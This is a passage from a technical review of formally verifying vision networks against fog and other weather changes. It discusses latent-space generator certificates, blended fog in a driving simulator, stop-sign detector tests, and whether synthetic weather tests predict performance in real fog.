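For fog on CIFAR-10, the repair increased the average certified radius by about 5% to 12% over Marabou with fixed lines. The average time per proof rose from 8–34 seconds to 58–141 seconds, depending on the networks. The gain was sometimes much larger on norm-ball problems for sigmoid classifiers. On one such network, the number of certified images rose from 57 to 96 when the repair started from another method's bounds.

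### Certified fog, brightness and shear

Wu and colleagues then trained a separate CVAE for each kind of change and tried to certify the first 100 correctly classified test pictures, with 20 minutes per proof. These are some of the results:

| Pictures | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
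| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Handwritten digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | Shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |

Proofs that ran out of time count as failures. This may affect the fog results most, because fog proofs took an average of 256 seconds at $\delta = 0.5$, compared with 18.5 seconds for brightness. Shear and rotation had the fewest successful proofs, and rotation was also hard to certify with hand-written formulas.

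In a further test, Wu and colleagues compared four ways of training a digit classifier, using 500 correctly classified pictures for the proofs:

| Training | Correct on unaltered digits | Correct on generated shear | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
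| Modelled shear | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Training on the modelled shear raised the certified share at $\delta = 0.1$ from 62.4% to 86.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by less than one percentage point. Some of the increase could be due to chance, because the previous table shows 76 of 100 pictures certified for an ordinarily trained classifier of the same design at the same shear and $\delta$, about 14 points above the 62.4% here. The comparison also measures accuracy on shear only with generated pictures, so it does not show how well the benefit carries over to digits slanted by the exact formula.

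Invariant risk minimisation, which favours features that work across several training environments, did almost as well as adversarial training on generated shear, but its certified share at $\delta = 0.1$ was only half as large. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on altered pictures is a poor substitute for verification. The table does not separate counterexamples from proofs that ran out of time, so part of the gap could also arise because one network is harder to verify than the other.

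### What a radius of 0.5 means

The radius $\delta$ is measured in standard deviations of the code, which depend on both the picture and the generator, and has no physical unit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the same $\delta$ can mean different things for different pictures. The counts of 86 for brightness and 11 for fog therefore do not show that the classifier is more robust to brightness changes than to fog, because the two sets may differ greatly in size.

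At $z = 0$, the centre of the ball, the decoder produces an alteration of roughly average strength rather than the clear picture, and other values of $z$ vary that alteration. A certificate with a small $\delta$ therefore covers a narrow range around medium fog, whereas a haze certificate covers the range from clear air up to its limit.

The brightness model for digits lets us roughly convert $\delta$ into a range of brightness increases. Wu and colleagues trained it on increases spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. If a single number in the code carries all of this variation and follows the prior network's prediction exactly, then $\delta = 0.1$ covers increases from about 0.23 to 0.27 and $\delta = 0.5$ covers about 0.15 to 0.35, so neither range includes the unaltered digit.

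### Whether the formula was really missing

The experiments do not test the argument about snow. Fog is the only weather they include, and the foggy images come from an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code, not from photographs. Fog therefore has an exact formula, as do brightness, contrast, blur, shear and rotation. Discussing their own digit experiments, Wong and Kolter say that an exact perturbation set is always better than a learned approximation. For a fixed cloud pattern, a verifier could have used the fog formula directly and reported the result as a blend strength.

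Learning could still help with random cloud patterns, which take far too many numbers to describe for input splitting to be practical. A CVAE reduces each pattern to eight numbers, but these can capture only the broadest differences between patterns. The certified set may therefore exclude some fog that the fog-generating code could produce.

Wong and Kolter also learned a perturbation set from real photographs of about 1,000 scenes, each shown under 25 different lighting conditions. They trained a network to label the material at each pixel and certified 12.4% of pixels at the radius that covers half of the lighting changes. The equivalent for fog would be photographs of the same scene in clear and foggy air, with everything else unchanged. Wu and colleagues accept that such data may be costly to collect but think the cost could be justified where safety is at stake.

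They also concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a failed proof is still useful because a person can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier misread a plausible picture or the generator produced an implausible one. In the second case, the generator needs more training data for that kind of picture.

This check works only when a proof fails. If the generator never produces dense fog, the classifier may pass, and there is no counterexample to expose the omission. To find it, a tester would have to take real foggy photographs and search the ball for the closest generated picture to each, as Wong and Kolter do to measure approximation error. A verifier could then place a norm ball around every generated picture to cover the remaining difference. But for errors of 18 brightness steps, the radius of that norm ball would be more than twice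 the 8/255 shift that is already hard to certify.

### Generators with measurable inputs

Parameters with a physical meaning avoid the problem of units. *Generate and Verify: Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) examines a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. A decoder trained on 10,000 labelled pictures from a driving simulator takes the true distance in metres and the car's angle, and produces a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels.

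The correct answer is now one of the inputs, so the proof does not need a labelled starting picture. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 cm by 0.6 degrees. For each cell, the solver dReal, which can handle sigmoids, tried to prove that the estimate stays within 25 cm of the true distance. It succeeded for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. The whole computation took 208 hours. Each counterexample gives a distance and an angle, so an engineer knows where the car would be when the network fails.

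A second decoder added a latent number for the width of a gap in the lane marking. Serrano and colleagues had to make its encoder very small because, with a larger one, changing this number also changed the car's apparent position. The solver proved that the error stayed within 50 cm in 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

The same approach could take visibility in metres as an input if the training pictures came with visibility measurements. The certificate would then cover a stated range of visibilities, but it would still be subject to the decoder's errors. Serrano and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.823 between the simulator's pictures and the decoder's versions, on a scale where 1 means identical.

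Later work extends proofs over latent codes to driving controllers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) encodes altered camera images as latent codes, encloses the codes in flat-sided regions and verifies the controller over each region. Its robustness tests cover brightness shifts of up to 0.2 and motion blur with kernels of up to six pixels.

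### Proofs that skip the picture

*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a system that avoids the computation needed to verify the generator. The generator and the classifier share an encoder, so they use the same latent code. The verifier starts from a range of codes and computes bounds only through the classifier's remaining layers. Because it doesn't have to bound thousands of pixel values, the method is practical for much larger images and generators.

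AuditAI does not need pairs of clear and altered pictures either. It uses generators trained on large collections of photographs and looks for directions in the latent space that change one visible property. In one test, the classifier has to detect green vegetation in photographs of towers while the cloudiness of the sky varies. With a latent radius of 0.5, the verifier failed to certify a correct answer for 2% of test pictures. This share rose to 14% at a radius of 1, 44% at 2 and 51% at 3.

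The shortcut weakens the guarantee because the proof covers codes rather than pictures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues checked 1,000 certified pictures by changing pixel brightness directly and report that 96 were open to attack. They take this as a sign that the certificates are robust. A sound proof about the pixels would have left none open to attack, so the result also shows that a certificate for latent brightness does not guarantee robustness to actual brightness changes. The true number of failures may be below 96 because the check relied on an incomplete verifier.

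During use, a program can also run each new picture through the shared encoder and accept the classifier's answer only if the resulting code lies within the certified range. For weather, this check would work only if the encoder placed unfamiliar fog outside that range.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* applies latent-space smoothing to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts and then derive the label from them. To account for mistakes in the predicted concepts, it also takes votes over copies of the list in which some concepts are flipped at random.

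Bharadhwaj and colleagues used human judgement to decide how large a latent radius should be. They showed online workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was real. Up to a radius of 1 the workers did little better than guessing, but at 4 they were right more than 70% of the time, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues recommend leaving radii that large out of the published guarantee. A similar study could set an upper limit on the radius for generated fog, but it would not show whether the generator leaves out kinds of fog that occur in practice.

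## Fog rendered in a driving simulator

A driving simulator can render the same view in clear air and in fog, and simulate a car driving through that fog, so engineers can compare a certificate with what the car does. The closest work to such a comparison is a September 2026 preprint by Ghalan and colleagues. Its networks steer a car rather than classify images, so the certificates bound how much fog can change the steering.

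### Certificates for steering

Ghalan and colleagues used a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For each road they trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The car drove at a constant 8.9 m/s (20 mph), and each network drove three laps in each condition.

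For each camera position, the simulator renders a clear picture $x_0$ and a foggy picture $x_1$. The perturbation set is the straight blend between them:

$$x(s) = x_0 + s\,(x_1 - x_0), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This makes the strength $s$ the only input to the proof. CROWN bounds the steering on each of 16 pieces of the range of $s$. With four pieces, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance.

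The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.50 m wide and the car 2.16 m, which leaves 0.668 m on either side. A constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ turns a car of wheelbase $L$ and speed $v$ away from the lane direction at a rate of $v\,\Delta\delta/L$, so after a time $T$ the car has drifted sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta.$$

With $L = 3.005$ m and $T = 1.85$ s, a steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 m. Ghalan and colleagues set $T$ from the steering errors at which cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and used the same value for the arterial road.

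The proof applies this tolerance to the average change in steering over the lap, not to each picture. At camera positions about 14 m apart, it calculates how far the disturbance moves the steering from the network's own output on the clear picture. A network gets a certificate if the average change stays within the tolerance for every choice of disturbance strengths, including choices that differ between positions. An earlier version that tested the worst single picture rejected networks that drove well.

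### Formula fog and rendered fog

Ghalan and colleagues first tried to generate the foggy pictures with Koschmieder's law. In the road area of the picture, the formula explained about 85% of the variation in the pixel values of CARLA's fog ($R^2 = 0.848$). But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, so they dropped the formula. Formulas for night-time pictures failed in the same way.

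With an $R^2$ of 0.848, the typical error is still about 39% of the standard deviation of the pixel values ($\sqrt{1 - 0.848} \approx 0.39$). If that standard deviation is 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the error is about 10 of the 255 brightness steps, which is more than the 8/255 shift that already makes norm-ball proofs difficult. Anyone who replaces one kind of fog with another should therefore compare the network's outputs as well as the images.

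The mismatch does not show that the formula is less realistic than the simulator. CARLA runs on the Unreal Engine, whose standard fog grows denser towards the ground, can start at a set distance from the camera and can have a maximum opacity. Epic Games' reference page for this fog, *unreal.ExponentialHeightFogComponent*, describes its behaviour as non-physical. CARLA's weather settings include fog density, distance and falloff, which suggests that it uses the same kind of fog. If the fog starts 10 m from the camera, for example, the road 8 m away stays clear, whereas Koschmieder's law gives a haze strength of 0.21 at that distance when visibility is 100 m.

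The standard scattering formula has also failed to match how colours change in real fog. *SynFog* (2024) describes an indoor fog chamber where a laser measures the fog density while a camera takes pictures. As the density rose, the colours in pictures simulated with the formula did not follow the trend in the real ones, but those from a more complete simulation of the light and the camera did. A fog chamber is much smaller than a road, so this result may not carry over to daylight fog outdoors.

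### Certificates compared with drives

The table lists the car's largest sideways drift in each condition and whether the network received a certificate. It leaves out clear conditions, for which the certificate is true by definition.

| Trained on | Condition | Highway drift | Highway certificate | Arterial drift | Arterial certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | yes | left the lane | no |
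| Clear only | Night | left the lane | no | left the lane | no |
| Clear only | Low sun | left the lane | no | left the lane | no |
| All four | Fog | 0.11 m | yes | 0.59 m | no |
| All four | Night | 0.26 m | yes | 0.30 m | no |
| All four | Low sun | 0.16 m | yes | 0.67 m | yes |

All six highway verdicts agree with the drives, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because $T$ was fitted to the same drives. However, the highway verdicts stay the same across a 1.7-fold range of $T$, so they do not depend on a precise fit. The arterial road is the better test, and four of its six verdicts agree with the drives.

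The test drives and the proof disagreed in two cases. The network trained on all four conditions drove the arterial road without leaving its lane in fog and at night, but received no certificate for either. Each lap had the same fog from start to finish, while the proof had to cover fog whose strength could change freely between 133 camera positions.

Suppose that at one position the network steers too far left at $s = 0.3$ and equally far right at $s = 0.9$, and that at the next position the directions are reversed. If the strength is the same at both positions, the two errors cancel. But with 0.3 at the first position and 0.9 at the second, both errors are to the left. Ghalan and colleagues found such combinations for both refused cases. The average error was 1.179 times the tolerance in fog and 1.210 times the tolerance, in the other direction, at night. Because these errors exceed the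 tolerance, no sound verifier could have certified either case, however tight its bounds.

Real fog can be patchy but does not usually switch between thick and thin every 14 m. A program could also use the existing calculations to check the narrower case, whether the network performs acceptably at every constant fog strength. For each of the 16 pieces, it would average the bounds over all positions and check whether the result stays within the tolerance.

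The network trained only on clear conditions can make larger steering errors at partial strength than at full strength. In full-strength fog on the arterial road, its average steering error is 0.69 of the tolerance, so a proof for the rendered fog alone would have succeeded. At $s = 0.41$, however, the error is 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, its error is 0.37 of the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times the tolerance at $s = 0.60$.

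Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The peaks cannot have caused those failures, because the laps were run at full strength, never at 0.41 or 0.60. At full strength, the average errors were within the tolerance.

A more likely cause is that averaging over a whole lap hides short errors. An error of ten times the tolerance at two of the 133 positions adds only 0.15 times the tolerance to the average, but by the drift formula it would push the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds. Once the car starts to drift, its camera also takes pictures from positions that the proof does not cover. An average over a few seconds of driving would detect more of these errors without flagging a single bad picture.

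The fog peak of 1.01 also depends on the choice of $T$. Shortening $T$ from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring the peak within the tolerance. At 1.5 seconds, the typical driver reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues cite, the fog peak would be 0.66 and the low-sun peak 1.23, so only the low-sun result would still show a failure at an intermediate strength.

A certificate also does not show how much room the car has left. The network received a certificate for low sun on the arterial road, where it drifted by 0.67 m, nearly the entire allowance. It was refused one at night, although it drifted by only 0.30 m. This is partly because the proof measures changes from the network's steering in clear conditions, where it already drifts by 0.40 m.

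The arterial results may also depend on which network was used. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on all four conditions, using two widths and eight random seeds. None passed a stricter driving test on that road, and every network that reached the fog stage failed that stage.

### Why a blend is not thinner fog

A strength of 0.41 sounds like fog at 41% of its full density, but for a view along a road it is not. Suppose that the full fog follows Koschmieder's law and has a haze strength $\varepsilon_i$ at pixel $i$. With $J_i$ for the clear pixel and $A$ for the haze colour, the blend is

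$$x_i(s) = (1 - s\,\varepsilon_i)\,J_i + s\,\varepsilon_i\,A.$$

The haze strength in the blend is therefore $s\,\varepsilon_i$. Fog with a fraction $k$ of the full density instead has the strength

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon_i)^k.$$

If $\varepsilon_i$ is the same at every pixel, some $k$ makes the two equal. If it varies, no single $k$ fits all the pixels.

Realistic densities show how large the difference is. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, present a collection of 666 simulated driving scenes with about 133,000 frames in total, each rendered in clear air and at three fog densities. The dense level has a visibility of 50 m and the light level about 165 m. Blending the dense fog with the clear picture at $s = 0.41$ gives these haze strengths:

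| Distance | Dense fog | Blend at 0.41 | Light fog | Visibility that would match the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 146 m |
| 20 m | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 177 m |
| 40 m | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 257 m |
| 100 m | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 570 m |

Up to 20 m, the blend looks much like light fog. At 100 m, an object keeps 17% of its contrast in light fog and 59% in the blend. The blend resembles a double exposure of a clear photograph and a very foggy one, with distant cars and trees showing through. CARLA's fog may not follow Koschmieder's law exactly, but any fog that hides distant objects more than near ones causes the same problem.

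A steering failure at $s = 0.41$ is therefore a failure on a blended picture, and thinner fog may or may not cause it. Likewise, a certificate for the whole blend does not cover thinner fog, because pictures of thinner fog are not among the blended pictures it covers. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet tested driving at the intermediate strengths but plan to. Setting the simulator to a lower fog density would test driving in thinner simulated fog, but checking the certificate itself would require feeding the blended pictures to the network as it drives.

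The problem hardly affects a flat traffic sign in a tight crop, because all of it is at nearly the same distance from the camera. For whole road scenes, a verifier could use renders at several fog densities and blend only between neighbouring ones. These shorter lines would more closely follow how the image actually changes as fog thickens, and CROWN could bound each line as before. Rain is harder, because CARLA's rain changes randomly over time, which a blend of two images cannot represent.

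### Stop signs in fog, low light and glare

The other large CARLA study of weather and signs uses tests rather than proofs. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines five widely used object detectors as a simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. Each detector assigns a confidence between 0 and 1 to every object it finds in an image. The average confidence of the five must reach 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, the distance it needs to stop on a dry road.

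The first set of tests varied cloud, rain, fog density and two sun angles at three levels each. Combined with four degrees of obstruction, this made 972 scenarios. Fog density and the height of the sun affected the detectors most. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added more severe weather and signs with altered colour, contrast and texture. Some of the individual results at the stopping distance were:

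| Sign | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden by an ambulance | Clear | about 0 |
| Partly hidden by a tree | Heavy rain, full cloud, fog at 57%, low sun | 0.70 |
| Altered | Clear, high sun | 0.40 |
| Altered | Clear air, glare | 0.40 |
| Altered | Fog at 71%, low sun | 0.02 |

In the last scenario, confidence reached 0.75 only 11–12 m from the sign, less than half the stopping distance. Fog and low sun changed together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The glare case is also ambiguous because its sun angle of −10 degrees is below the horizon and represents night in other scenarios. The fog percentages are simulator settings and do not translate directly into visibility.

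Confidence sometimes fell as the car got closer. With the altered sign in clear weather and high sun, it dropped from about 0.70 at 22.55 m to 0.42 at 16.55 m. Signs are normally easier to read from closer up or through thinner haze, but neither change guarantees that a network will keep classifying a sign correctly.

The test was also too lenient for wet roads. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 mph needs about 51 m to stop on wet asphalt, but they applied the dry-road limit in rain too. They also ran a few tests with a real car, but with a person standing in front of the sign rather than fog, so those tests do not confirm the fog results.

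Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With ten levels instead of three for each of the five weather settings, the first set would have grown from 972 to 400,000 scenarios. The number of cases grows similarly in proofs that rely on input splitting.

### An aircraft in bright and dark conditions

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) examine TaxiNet without bounding the network. TaxiNet is a Boeing network that uses a camera picture to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway and which way it points. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

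The method first divides labelled pictures into a bright set and a dark set. For each combination of lighting, position and heading, it counts how often the network gives each possible estimate. It then combines these frequencies with a model of the controller and the aircraft's movement to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. A program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

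TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright pictures and 53.87% of dark ones. The following probabilities are for two stretches of 20 steps each. They are the worst case over all starting conditions in which the aircraft is near the centreline and roughly straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
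| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Frequencies from both sets combined | 0.307 |

The combined figure is ten times the risk in bright conditions but just over half the risk in the dark. A single score for mixed weather could similarly hide poor performance in fog.

If the order of the conditions is unknown, the method can still give an upper limit. It looks for a requirement on the aircraft's possible positions that keeps the risk below $e$ in every condition and still holds after each stretch without an error. The risk over $k$ stretches is then at most

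$$1 - (1-e)^k.$$

Watson and colleagues prove this for any mixture of bright and dark stretches, with $e = 0.306$. The limit is already 84% after five stretches, so it offers little practical assurance.

The approach works for networks of any size because it needs only their outputs, but the probabilities it guarantees apply to the model and depend on the sampled pictures. The chain also draws a new estimate at every step, whereas a real aircraft takes a series of similar pictures, so the network may repeat the same mistake several times in a row. Watson and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers.

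To apply the method to fog, engineers would need labelled pictures for each range of visibility, such as 50 to 100 m and 100 to 200 m. The method would treat all fog within a range as one condition. Watson and colleagues leave continuously changing conditions to future work.

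## Weather test data and what a certificate implies for real fog

Video-editing software can add snow, rain and haze to street footage in more detail than a formula with a few parameters can. Testing a classifier on such footage does not prove how it will behave at weather levels between those tested, but it does cover effects that verifiers cannot easily handle.

### Traffic signs in graded weather

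In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) present more than two million pictures of 14 types of traffic sign, taken from Belgian street videos and a game engine. They used Adobe After Effects to add rain, snow, haze, darkness, a dirty lens and other effects, each at five levels of severity.

The haze in these pictures combines a partly opaque radial gradient with smoothing and changes in exposure, brightness and contrast, rather than being a uniform blend. Temel and colleagues also positioned it by hand in every frame to suggest depth. Its levels therefore do not correspond to values of haze strength or visibility.

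Simple classifiers trained on 7,292 real pictures without added effects were tested on 3,334 pictures for each effect and level. For most classifiers, rain reduced accuracy most steeply at level 1, the mildest setting, because the drops already cover much of the scene. In haze, a small convolutional network stayed fairly accurate at all five levels.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses the same collection to test whether a model of mild weather prepares a classifier for severe weather. Robey trained a network to turn clear pictures (level 0) into pictures with level 1 snow. A random code varies the result, so each clear picture has many snowy versions. All the classifiers trained on levels 0 and 1, and some also trained on versions from the weather model. None of them saw levels 2 to 5 before the test. Robey repeated the procedure for haze and other effects.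 These are the accuracies over five trials:

| Training | Snow, level 2 | Snow, level 5 | Haze, level 2 | Haze, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0% | 52.8% | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Adversarial pixel changes | 88.4% | 56.1% | 89.3% | 51.1% |
| One random version | 89.6% | 68.4% | 89.0% | 58.8% |
| Five random versions | 90.2% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 62.5% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 90.2% | 68.4% | 89.1% | 60.4% |
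| Worst version found by gradient search | 89.4% | 58.3% | 75.8% | 47.0% |

Robey summarises the snow results as a loss of nearly 40% for ordinary classifiers and 20 to 25% for those trained with the weather model. These figures match the table if read as shares of the accuracy at level 2. In percentage points, the ordinary classifier loses 35 and most of the weather-trained ones lose 21 to 22, but the one trained with gradient search loses 31. Weather training helps less in haze and hardly at all in rain, because even the ordinary classifier loses only about five points in rain.

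Training on adversarial pixel changes helps little in snow and not at all in severe haze, which is further evidence that norm-ball robustness is a poor substitute for weather robustness. The same software produced the snow at every level, so the results do not show that the weather model prepares a classifier for real snow.

Robey's ordinary classifier loses 38 points in haze, while haze hardly affected the network that Temel and colleagues tested. Preprocessing may explain part of the difference. Temel and colleagues normalised the pictures, subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, and they credit normalisation for the stable results in darkness. If they calculated the average and standard deviation separately for each picture, this step would also cancel the uniform part of the haze. The two studies also used different networks and training pictures, so testing this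 explanation would require changing only the preprocessing.

### When the change varies across the picture

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested two networks on the German traffic signs, one with 99.0% accuracy and one with 97.4%. For each image change, they took every picture the network classified correctly and searched for a changed version that it misclassified. The robustness score is the share of pictures for which they found none. Because a search can miss errors, the score is an upper limit on the true share.

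Both networks scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation and changes of brightness or hue. The listed changes do not include haze. When every pixel could shift independently within a small limit, the less accurate network scored about 50% and the more accurate one scored almost zero. Both networks also became much more fragile when brightness could vary across the sign, as it does when sunlight reflects off part of a surface.

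Combining changes caused further errors. The score was 94.7% for sideways shifts alone, 93.0% for scaling alone, and 85.5% for both together. At most 12.3% of the pictures failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% withstood each change separately but not the combination. Similarly, a haze certificate does not cover haze on a sign that is also tilted or off-centre.

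Gao and colleagues found a larger effect of uneven conditions when they searched for haze that misleads ImageNet classifiers. Their search starts from a fixed haze density and brightness and changes them in ten small steps. It fooled four networks on 2.9% to 9.1% of the pictures when density and brightness were uniform across each picture, and on 96.4% to 99.95% when both could vary smoothly.

The low rates for even haze are not certificates. The high rates for uneven haze show that a certificate for even haze could not simply be extended to every smooth uneven pattern. They do not measure how often natural fog causes errors, because the search chose each pattern to mislead a particular network. However, the patterns also misled other networks on 20% to 46% of the pictures, compared with 2% to 7% for even haze.

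### Photographs taken in real fog

Some traffic-sign datasets include photographs taken in real haze. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) lists haze among the conditions in two datasets, the German GTSDB, with 900 images and 1,206 signs, and the Chinese CTSD, with 1,100 images and 1,574 signs. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows real hazy images from a third dataset, CCTSDB. Each of these images shows a different scene, whereas software can add several levels of haze to the same scene.

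A tester can measure a classifier's accuracy with only labelled hazy photographs of signs. To check whether a formula could have produced one of those photographs, the tester also needs a clear photograph of the same sign from the same position.

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, comes closer to this. It pairs street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow with photographs of the same places in normal conditions. But traffic, lighting and the camera's exact position change between visits.

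Small differences in position matter because a certificate compares individual pixels. Suppose a sign fills a picture 32 pixels wide, and a car photographs it from 40 m in fog and from 39.5 m in clear air. The sign is 1.3% larger in the clear picture, so its edges sit about 0.2 pixels further out. Where a digit of brightness 0.2 meets the sign's face of brightness 0.6, this shift can change a pixel by 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. Software can correct much of this mismatch, but it cannot recover how the scene was lit on a different day.

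A fixed camera pointed at a real road sign would avoid most of these problems. It could photograph the sign every few minutes as fog clears, while a sensor next to it records visibility. The light would still change as the sun rises.

### From synthetic tests to natural conditions

In an early comparison of 204 ImageNet classifiers, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural distribution shifts. This suggests that engineers may still need to collect foggy photographs to choose between networks, because good results in synthetic weather may not predict good results in real weather.

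Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made the comparison for real weather. They used networks that assign a category, such as road or car, to every pixel. The networks had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of city street photographs. Agnihotri and colleagues tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C effects at severity 3, and on ACDC. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agree across networks:

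| Synthetic test | Recorded condition | Correlation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 effects | ACDC overall | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Performance on synthetic frost is a much better predictor of which networks do well in real fog than performance on synthetic fog, even though frost adds ice crystals to the picture. This is possibly because some networks are better in nearly all difficult conditions, so even an unrelated test can partly predict their ranking.

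ImageNet-C fog adds a random cloud pattern that does not depend on distance, so the weak result for fog is not evidence against Koschmieder's law. Testing the law would require repeating the comparison with fog that thickens with distance. The correlations also compare whole networks, so they do not show that a network makes the same mistakes in synthetic and real weather, or that its accuracy is similar in both.

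*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a similar comparison and concludes that researchers do not need to photograph difficult conditions. That may be reasonable for a rough ranking based on the average of many effects, but a synthetic fog test that explains 12% of the variation cannot replace photographs of real fog.

Two other studies of classifiers give mixed evidence. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that the ranking of training methods under natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where one fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three distilled networks scored about 71%. Fine-tuning and training from scratch were each tested with only one network, so chance in training could account for some of these gaps. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that retraining a network on equal parts real and generated pictures improved its accuracy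 on a shifted set of real photographs, with no significant loss on ImageNet.

*CNS-Bench* also finds that the ranking of classifiers changes with the strength of a contrast change, which a single average hides. The ranking of the networks that Paterson and colleagues tested changed similarly as haze thickened. None of these studies measured whether networks with higher certified haze limits are more accurate in real fog. Researchers could test this on existing photographs by comparing the rankings of ten or more sign classifiers by haze threshold and by accuracy on hazy signs.

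### Four conditions for relying on a certificate

A certificate guarantees correct answers in real fog only if these conditions hold:

1. Real foggy pictures lie on the path of pictures that the formula generates, or within a certified distance of it.
2. The certified range covers every combination of visibility and distance at which the car has to read the sign.
3. The certified pictures represent the signs, cameras and lighting that the car will meet.
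4. The car runs the network that the verifier analysed and prepares pictures in the same way.

If a condition fails, the car may still read the sign correctly, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

Of these, the match between real fog and the formula is the least well measured. Ghalan and colleagues found that a steering network reacted much more strongly to formula fog than to a simulator's fog, but both were synthetic. For a flat sign, Koschmieder's law leaves out some blur, camera noise and patchy fog. Blending stored pixel values instead of light adds an avoidable error. For a sign with digits at 0.2 on a face at 0.6, the gap between the physical picture and the nearest picture the simple blend can produce reaches 0.034, or nearly nine brightness steps, at a haze strength of about 0.25.

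The range of haze strengths a certificate has to cover follows from the conversion between haze strength and visibility. On three of the six published pictures, each of the two small networks with haze proofs reached a certified limit of 0.70, which corresponds to a sign 40 m away at a visibility of 100 m. If a car at 30 mph needs 25.55 m to stop for a sign, the limit must be 0.53 at a visibility of 100 m and 0.78 at 50 m. On a wet road the car needs about 51 m, which raises these limits to 0.78 and 0.95. Signs must also be certified at the sizes they appear from these distances.

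How well the certified pictures represent actual driving depends on how researchers collected them. Temel and colleagues note that the German benchmark contains only daytime pictures. A certificate based on those pictures provides no evidence about a sign lit by a car's headlights, where fog scatters the car's own light back into the camera. Differences between countries also matter, since accuracy dropped on Chinese signs in the 2026 verification competition.

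Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to assess whether a guarantee still applies in a new environment. They record how often a vision system makes each possible estimate and calculate a range for each probability. They then calculate the highest risk that any probabilities in those ranges would allow. Using data from the new environment, they estimate how likely the true probabilities there are to lie within the ranges. The result is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the risk is at most 1%". They tested the method on a simple route-following task and a toy car climbing a hill, but not on anything as varied as fog on a road.

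The match between the verified and deployed programs is easier to check. Shrinking a picture by averaging its pixels causes no difficulty for uniform haze, because adding the haze before or after shrinking gives the same result. The order does matter for compression and automatic exposure, so a verifier has to include them or allow for their effects as errors. The classifier's certificate also does not help if fog prevents the car's detector from finding the sign, because the classifier then never receives a picture.

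### Certifying a band around the haze path

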